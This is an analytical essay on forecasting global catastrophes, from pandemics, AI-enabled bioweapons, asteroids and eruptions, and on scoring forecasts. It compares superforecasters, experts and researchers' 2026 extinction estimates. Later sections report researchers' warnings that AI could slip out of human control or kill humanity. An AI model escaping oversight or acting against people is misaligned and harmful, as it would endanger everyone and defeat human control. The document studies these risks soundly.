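The risk may also be growing. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that environmental change is bringing new diseases to humans more often. They calculate that if the rate of emergence tripled, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about every 127 years, and the 38% lifetime risk would double to 76%.

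None of these epidemics would be a global catastrophe. To kill a tenth of humanity evenly over five years, an epidemic would need an intensity of 20 deaths per thousand people a year, about 3.5 times that of the 1918 influenza. Killing that many in one year would take 100 per thousand. If the curve continued, epidemics would reach the lower intensity about once in 1,000 years and the higher one about once in 3,000. The chance of a natural pandemic on this scale by 2100 would then be between 2% and 7%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put it at 1%, according to Hadshar.

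Their lower figure is reasonable, because the curve describes a world without modern medicine and no epidemic since 1600 has come near these intensities. The further the curve is extended, the less the data support the result. In a conference abstract, also from 2021, Marani and colleagues extended it to a pandemic that kills most of the world's population and estimated that one would now occur at least every 12,000 years on average, but a record of about 350 years is too short to test that estimate.

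Epidemics can kill most of a region's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. But a disease would have to be extremely lethal and reach nearly every community on Earth to kill everyone. They found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this by itself.

### Epidemics that people cause

The record of natural epidemics is a poor guide to outbreaks that start with a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack, because advances in biology could make these more likely. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about how AI might change the risk.

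The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median participant did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But when the researchers and the biosecurity organization SecureBio compared OpenAI's o3 model with real virologists, they found that AI had already reached it.

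The risk may be lower than 1.5% a year, even though the condition for that forecast has come true, because a later experiment suggests that good test scores overstate how much AI helps in practice. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with access to AI and some with only the internet. The median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

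Forecasters had therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. After learning the trial's results, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and stronger models may help more. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

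Safeguards affect these forecasts about as much as AI does. In one scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI gives half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, and the median expert's estimate of the annual risk rises to 1.25%. That estimate drops back to 0.4% if AI companies protect their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA have to screen customers and orders.

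A global catastrophe would kill 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, so none of these figures is an estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe.

### Eruptions and asteroids

Very large volcanic eruptions are so rare that even a geological record spanning millions of years leaves their frequency uncertain. The Toba supervolcano in Indonesia erupted about 74,000 years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that estimates of how often eruptions of that size occur range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. These estimates imply that the chance of one in the next century is between 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 600. More recent evidence makes it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, as scientists once thought.

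Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that last hundreds of thousands of years, occur only about once every 20 to 30 million years and probably contributed to three of the five great mass extinctions. An asteroid about ten kilometers wide is the leading explanation for the extinction that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

Astronomers can improve on a base rate for asteroids because they can observe them directly. They have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and from this they estimate a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one will hit Earth in the next hundred years. Smaller asteroids are harder to find. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, has proposed treating any asteroid over 100 meters wide as a possible global threat, because nobody knows how well modern civilization would cope with the damage.

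A forecast for a single asteroid can change quickly. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon calculated that it had a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. NASA's estimate passed 1% in January 2025, peaked at 3.1% on February 18, and fell below 0.01% within a week. The asteroid is about 60 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city but below Baum's threshold.

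More precise observations caused both the rise and the fall. Suppose early observations leave the asteroid's possible positions spread evenly along a line 1.27 million kilometers long when it crosses Earth's orbit. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide and covers 1% of that line, so the chance of impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to a third of its length and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero.

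The 3.1% estimate was therefore not a mistake, since about 97 in 100 asteroids given such an estimate should miss. The rise in January also gave no reason to expect a further rise in March. If astronomers had expected one, they should have raised their estimate immediately.

Few other forecasts of disaster are as easy to check, because the astronomers knew which observations would settle the question and when they could make them.

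### What humanity's survival shows

Adding up the known natural hazards would leave out any that scientists have not discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by starting from how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

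*e*^(−*μt*)

If the natural risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10%, so the risk is probably lower than that too. If the count starts with the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, a 10% chance of survival corresponds to a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year.

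Over a century, the last two upper limits come to roughly 0.1% and 0.01%, and the true risk could be far lower. Anyone who accepts the 2022 superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 therefore has to attribute nearly all of that risk to human activity.

The limits apply only to extinction. Humanity could have lost a tenth of its population many times in 200,000 years without dying out, so its survival is weak evidence about how often natural disasters cause a global catastrophe.

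The argument also assumes that natural hazards are no more dangerous now than they were for early humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that technology, a larger population and a wider geographic range have, if anything, made people safer. Baum replies that the estimate ignores how these hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. Modern societies depend on power grids and imported grain, which hunter-gatherers did not. Eight billion people spread over every continent are harder to wipe out than a few thousand in Africa, but an otherwise survivable eruption could lead to mass starvation if global trade collapsed.

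### Can survivors trust their own record?

A deeper objection is that humanity's record of survival would look reassuring however dangerous the past was, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study the record. Writers on extinction call this effect the "anthropic shadow". If it is strong, humanity may have faced a high risk all along and been lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by modeling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own history. In their simplest model, a species can gain this ability by chance at any time. Suppose this typically takes a million years, while extinction typically comes after a thousand. Nearly every species then dies out before it has any scientists. The few exceptions develop science after about a thousand years on average, so their scientists would look back on a short history.

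Scientists today observe a human history of at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the extinction rate were that high. This long history is therefore still good evidence of a low risk, even though only survivors can observe it. In this model, allowing for the anthropic shadow loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. For example, the limit of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000 at most.

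The shadow is much stronger if science always takes about the same time to develop. If it always took 195,000 years, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, and only humanity's last 5,000 years would count as evidence about extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because chance plays a part in nearly all biological and cultural change. They also point out that if the time were fixed at 200,000 years and the extinction risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the odds against surviving that long would be more than 100 million to one. Someone who accepts that humanity was that lucky has little reason to rule out that it developed science early by luck.

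Data on other species are less affected by this bias, because people could still exist to study the fossils of mammals that died out. The limits are consistent with mammal extinction rates and with how long other human-like species lasted.

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example supports a more general reply. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. The comparison is imperfect because the prisoner was alive before the shooting and could wonder what would happen, while nobody alive today was around 200,000 years ago. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether that difference matters.

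The objection is weaker for the nuclear record. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them. People could easily be alive in 2026 after a nuclear war in 1962 or 1983, so the absence of such a war is evidence about how likely one was. Only a war that killed nearly everyone would be missing from the record as extinction is.

### Technologies without a record

For AI, the lack of any long record is a more serious problem than the anthropic shadow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that humanity's long survival does not guarantee safety from dangers that earlier humans did not face, such as nuclear and biological warfare. Advanced AI is also new, so we cannot infer that it is safe from humanity's two million years of survival without it.

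Laplace's rule also doesn't help when the record is short. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so by the end of 2026 the world will have had widely used chatbots for about four years. If none has killed a tenth of humanity by then, the rule puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the following ten years at 10/15, or 67%. It would give the same chance to anything else no chatbot has done, such as curing every cancer. The figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance of any event in the first year. Four years of evidence on AI is too little to correct that assumption, while the eighty years of evidence on nuclear weapons can largely correct it.

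A forecaster can estimate the risk from AI using the history of something similar, but the estimate depends on what counts as similar. Electricity and aviation transformed society without causing a global catastrophe, so someone who groups AI with them will expect a low risk. A forecaster who thinks AI could become more capable than people may instead compare its arrival with that of Europeans in the Americas, which was disastrous for the people already there. Which comparison is better depends on how powerful AI will become and whether people will be able to control it, and past frequencies cannot settle either question.

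## How past forecasts scored

When past events provide no usable base rate, as with AI, people often judge a forecast by the forecaster's record. To do this, they need a way to score probabilities and enough forecasts with known outcomes.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80%:

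- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters in Metaculus's 2018–2019 AI tournament averaged 0.146 on the questions that had resolved, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). A well-calibrated forecaster who answered every question with either 82% or 18% would average about the same.

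A forecaster cannot improve her expected score by exaggerating or by hedging. If she believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, she should expect an average score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only if she reports what she believes. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, also rewards honesty but punishes overconfidence much more. The worst possible Brier score on a question is 1, whereas a forecaster who gives no chance to an event that then happens receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success can offset.

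### From political experts to superforecasters

Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked them for the probabilities of several possible outcomes, then waited to see which occurred. The experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on AI Impacts' first survey, acknowledges this but argues that AI researchers may still be able to foresee AI progress, because long-run progress in many technologies has been quite regular and averaging many people's predictions removes some of their individual errors.

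Tetlock and his colleagues later entered forecasting tournaments funded by the US government, with thousands of volunteers answering questions about world events. They called the most accurate volunteers, roughly the top 2%, "superforecasters". Karger told 80,000 Hours that these tournaments showed ordinary people could match, and perhaps beat, experts in some fields. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

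This is an impressive lead, but the year 2100 is about ninety times as far away as 300 days. *Is It So Much to Ask* (Dickens, 2025) cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters. Nobody knows whether people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades.

### How the 2022 tournament's early questions turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The largest surprises were in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

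| Probability given to the AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
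| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. That overstates their advantage, because the same improvements in language models probably led to all four results, but the difference is still substantial.

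Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

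Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Even so, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. Such rules score well until something unexpected happens, so this result is no reason to assume that AI will stop improving.

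Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak. They did not beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts helps because some errors cancel out. Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, but a combined forecast of 70% scores a better 0.09. Errors that most people share do not cancel, so a large crowd can still be badly wrong about AI.

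### Other forecasts about AI

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores, and the results on tests such as MATH were far higher than AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still forecast too little progress. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best.

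In an older Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, where higher is better and a forecaster who claimed to know nothing would score zero. The average for all resolved Metaculus questions with numerical answers was 2.17, so AI seems unusually hard to forecast.

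Most of the newer forecasts have not resolved yet, but early results suggest that experts still underestimate how well AI will score on tests. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its expert panel, says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's spring 2026 forecast of the software tasks AI could handle by the end of that year had also nearly come true before the survey closed.

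Bold public predictions have tended to err in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent claims, five of which had settled by September 2026. It counts one as correct, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and four as misses. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then. The fourth miss is an older claim by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't apply to AI forecasts in general.

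Three of those four misses were about AI's effect on people's work, while most of the underestimates were about tests. The laboratory trial with novices fits this pattern, since forecasters expected AI to help beginners far more than it did. The *AI 2027* scenario, a much more aggressive forecast than the panels', predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. The pattern may not last, since there are so few cases, but it matters for catastrophe forecasts because an ability measured by a test can cause deaths only if someone, or the AI itself, acts on it.

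AI systems now make forecasts too, and the best are about as good as skilled humans on short-run questions. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 results, a team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters to a group can make its forecasts worse.

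Developers can also test an AI forecaster on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand. This could produce a long track record much faster than a person could build one. But as Astral Codex Ten notes, researchers still need to learn how quickly accuracy falls on less conventional questions, and human extinction is a highly unconventional one.

### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

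The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run scores would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none were statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that, with only 38 questions and participants of similar skill, luck hid a real relationship between accuracy and beliefs about risk. Another is that the questions tested the wrong knowledge, since someone can forecast the price of hydrogen well without knowing anything about whether people could control a superhuman machine.

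Even a good record of forecasting AI progress would leave much of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved. In the institute's 2023 debate, the skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass human mental performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by that date differed more than a hundredfold. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad result has shown some insight into how fast AI improves, but not into what happens once it is powerful.

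In the 2025 scoring, superforecasters did no better than experts overall and did worse on AI. This weakens a common argument for favoring the superforecasters' low estimates, which is that superforecasters have the better record. It is a reason to give the experts more weight on the speed of AI progress, but it does not show that their 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

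According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results, participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of risk. That may reflect better judgment, or it may just be that people with unusually high estimates found it harder to guess what everyone else would say.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

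### What a quiet decade proves

Forecasts of catastrophe have the same imbalance. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of a global catastrophe in the next ten years, another gives 10%, and nothing happens. The person who said 1% had given a 99% chance to a quiet decade, and the person who said 10% had given it 90%. The evidence therefore favors the lower forecast by

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 to 1

Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favor the lower one by about 52% to 48%. At that rate, it would take 320 years without the event to reach odds of 20 to 1. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be even weaker evidence about the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, favoring the superforecasters over the experts by about 1.03 to 1. Astral Codex Ten notes that participants were smart enough to realize how little survival would prove.

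More confident predictions are much easier to test.

| Forecast of catastrophe within ten years | Chance it gives to a quiet decade | What a quiet decade shows, compared with a forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 against |
| 50% | 50% | 2 to 1 against |
| 90% | 10% | 9.9 to 1 against |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 against |

A forecast of 10% therefore poses little risk to the forecaster's reputation, but that doesn't make it wrong. If the catastrophe happened, it would favor the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

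Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the Normal Tech essay, argue that testing forecasters on many different unlikely events, instead of waiting for one, would still not show who estimates such risks well. In the essay's original version, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

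The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. Even for those events, reporting 1% adds at most 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, and luck on the other questions changes the score far more.

But the calculation assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, their luck on most questions is the same and cancels out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough with the Brier score, and only about 800 of them would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The exaggerating forecaster would expect eight of the 800 to happen, and about four would. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. They would still have to assume that someone who exaggerates the risk of, say, a bank failure or a coup also exaggerates the risk of human extinction.

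### Do extinction forecasts rest on anything?

In Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor say they reposted their essay in September 2026 because talk of "p(doom)" had become more influential than ever. The term means a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They argue that to justify a probability to a skeptic, a forecaster can only point to how often similar events have happened, derive the number from a trusted theory, or ask people to trust her judgment because of her record.

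They think past cases, theory and a forecaster's track record all fail to support estimates of the risk of AI extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they use. Elections and wars are less alike but still have precedents. Nothing in the past resembles the creation of a machine that could wipe out humanity, and no theory predicts what such a machine would do. A good record on elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster about an alien landing.

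Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that tournament participants wrote down, and found mostly speculation. In one scenario, AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone. In their view, the forecasters had no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. They see the spread of the answers as a sign of this. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

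The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She says predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, a judgment that requires some knowledge of the risk.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected comparisons that people have used for superhuman AI, including the effects of human intelligence, corporations and existing AI systems. Depending on how he combined and interpreted them, the starting estimate for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His collection undermines the claim that no comparison is possible, but the highest estimate is about 1,700 times the lowest, which supports the claim that comparisons cannot produce a reliable number.

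Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the forecasts are too high, partly because people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but the same forecasters have underestimated what AI can do, so a general tendency to exaggerate AI cannot fully explain their forecasts.

They also argue, less convincingly, that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of her range because the logarithmic score penalizes very low forecasts so heavily when an event occurs. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, her best forecast is the average, about 5%, because that is the overall chance of the event given what she knows. The average is far above 0.01% because she gives the 10% possibility equal weight, not because the scoring rule distorts her forecast.

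Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, answered the original essay a month later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that everyone makes claims about the future and that refusing to use numbers only makes them vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it has no more of a track record than a numerical probability would. Their defense is that people who want to limit others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

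Hickman's best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance on December 15, 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, articles in *Foreign Policy* and *Al Jazeera* said an invasion was unlikely or would not happen. The forecasters did well even though the invasion had no exact precedent. But they could watch troops gather at the border and knew of many earlier invasions, so their success is weak evidence about how reliable forecasts of extinction are.

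Stating forecasts as numbers also lets people check them for contradictions, which can expose careless forecasts decades before anyone learns the outcome, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Hickman's essay accidentally provides an example. She imagines a person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures contradict one another, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the person's original estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead.

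Hickman also suggests distrusting people who say AI is all hype if its progress keeps surprising them. That is sensible for claims about what AI will be able to do. The tournament's results give less support for applying it to claims about extinction, because forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on risk.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, and they want every forecast explained. Karger concedes to 80,000 Hours that nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities reliably, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He also thinks officials will struggle to rely on a number from strangers who haven't explained their reasoning.

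Hickman still disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how much weight forecasts of catastrophe should carry in costly decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. Hickman asks what that range is. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could be worthwhile at almost any plausible level of risk, but a halt to advanced AI development is much easier to justify if the chance of catastrophe is 10% than if it is 0.01%. No forecaster has a record from which a government could judge which figure is closer.

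## Individual warnings and public opinion in 2025 and 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon, 27, had worked at the two companies for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that Coxon's posts on X received more than 170 million views within days.

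Other researchers then gave their own estimates of the danger in social media posts, interviews and talks. Most of these estimates were far higher than any from the forecasting panels. None came with resolution criteria, and some lacked a date or a probability.

### What the researchers said

In his best-known claim, Coxon wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The claim gives a date but no probability, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

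In interviews he gave shorter periods. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that in aggressive scenarios AI would be out of control by the end of 2027. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, reports that he gave the BBC a worst case of two years, and six months to a year for a scenario involving swarms of AI agents. These estimates are for how soon things could go wrong, not when he expects them to. Loss of control could also come years before any extinction.

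Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied to Coxon the next day. He agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. He is worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which he thinks could emerge once AI systems start improving themselves. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system and is not clearly on track to have one.

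In the same week, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He was probably reacting to Hubinger's number, which was already in the news, so the two statements should not count as independent estimates. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He had earlier told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

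The highest figure came from Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, a Hindi news article, reports that when someone asked him for a percentage, he answered 70% within three years if there is no regulation or slowdown. He also said that both were still quite possible. The headline gives the 70% and three years but leaves out the condition. This is a secondhand account of a short exchange on social media, so it deserves less weight than a forecast published with its reasoning.

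In October, former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner told a conference in India that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to the tabloid report *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (RadarOnline, 2026).

In a CNN article carried by Scripps News, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that the death of everyone on Earth is "the most likely outcome". He gives neither a percentage nor a date. The title of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the prediction conditional on someone building superhuman AI, so Soares could hold this view whether he expected such an AI in 2028 or in 2070.

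### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Probability | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Average annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | All humans die | Ten years | None stated | Over 1% |
| Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | All humans die | Ten years | None stated | 1% |
| Turner | One in three | All humans die | Ten years | None stated | 4% |
| Williams | 70% | All humans die | Three years | No regulation or slowdown | 33% |
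| Coxon | None given | All humans die | End of the decade | None stated | Unknown |
| Soares | "Most likely" | All humans die | None given | Someone builds superhuman AI | Unknown |
| Expert panel, median | 1% | Over 10% of humanity dies | End of 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 0.2% |

The gap between the individuals and the panel is wider than it looks because they forecast different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the risk of a global catastrophe, so its figure for extinction alone should be lower still. At the panel's annual rates for rapid progress, the risk of catastrophe over the ten years to September 2036 would be about 2%. Hubinger gives at least five times that probability to a much worse event, and his estimate is not conditional on rapid progress.

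His view of the next few years may be closer to the panel's. He considers today's models a low risk, so he presumably places most of the danger later in the decade.

The warnings also differ widely. Williams's estimate of the annual risk is about thirty times Hubinger's, although both men work on safety at leading AI companies. Three years without a catastrophe, regulation or a slowdown would be about 3.2 times as likely under Hubinger's estimate as under Williams's (0.97/0.30).

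But people might disagree about whether the condition had held. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to pace their progress, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. If nothing terrible happens by late 2029, someone could defend the 70% by saying that this was the slowdown Williams had in mind. The 70% also applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown, so his overall forecast could be lower. For example, if regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, the overall figure would be 0.5 × 70% plus 0.5 × 10%, or 40%.

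Two other statements from the same weeks are not comparable to extinction forecasts. Amodei has given a 10–25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe", which need not mean extinction, and International Business Times quotes the range without a date. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told CNN that superintelligence is "going to happen" unless people take deliberate steps to stop it.

News reports can lose or change these details within a day. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's estimate to Coxon and shortens the horizon from ten years to about four, although the article itself gives the estimate correctly. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, less than half the headline's figure.

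### How much insiders know

People inside AI companies are worth listening to because they use models months before anyone else and know about failures that outsiders may never learn of. Outside forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress on tests. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in pace relied partly on data the public could not see. Hubinger, who says that AI is starting to improve itself faster than Anthropic expected, is well placed to observe whether it is.

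Hubinger is also well placed to say whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, because that is his team's job. His admission that it doesn't have one may be the most informative part of his statement, since it concerns his own work. But nobody can work out from the lack of a plan whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 70%. To estimate the risk, he has to judge how a system nobody has built would behave, and access to today's models helps much less with that.

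The people who speak out are also not a random sample of insiders. Suppose 1,000 researchers have access to the same unreleased models, and 900 of them put the risk of extinction at 1% while the other 100 put it at 20%. The average estimate is 2.9%. If one in ten of the more worried group speaks publicly, but only one in 300 of the others does, the public hears from thirteen people whose average estimate is 15.6%. The public would then get a badly distorted picture of what insiders think, even if all thirteen were honest and well informed.

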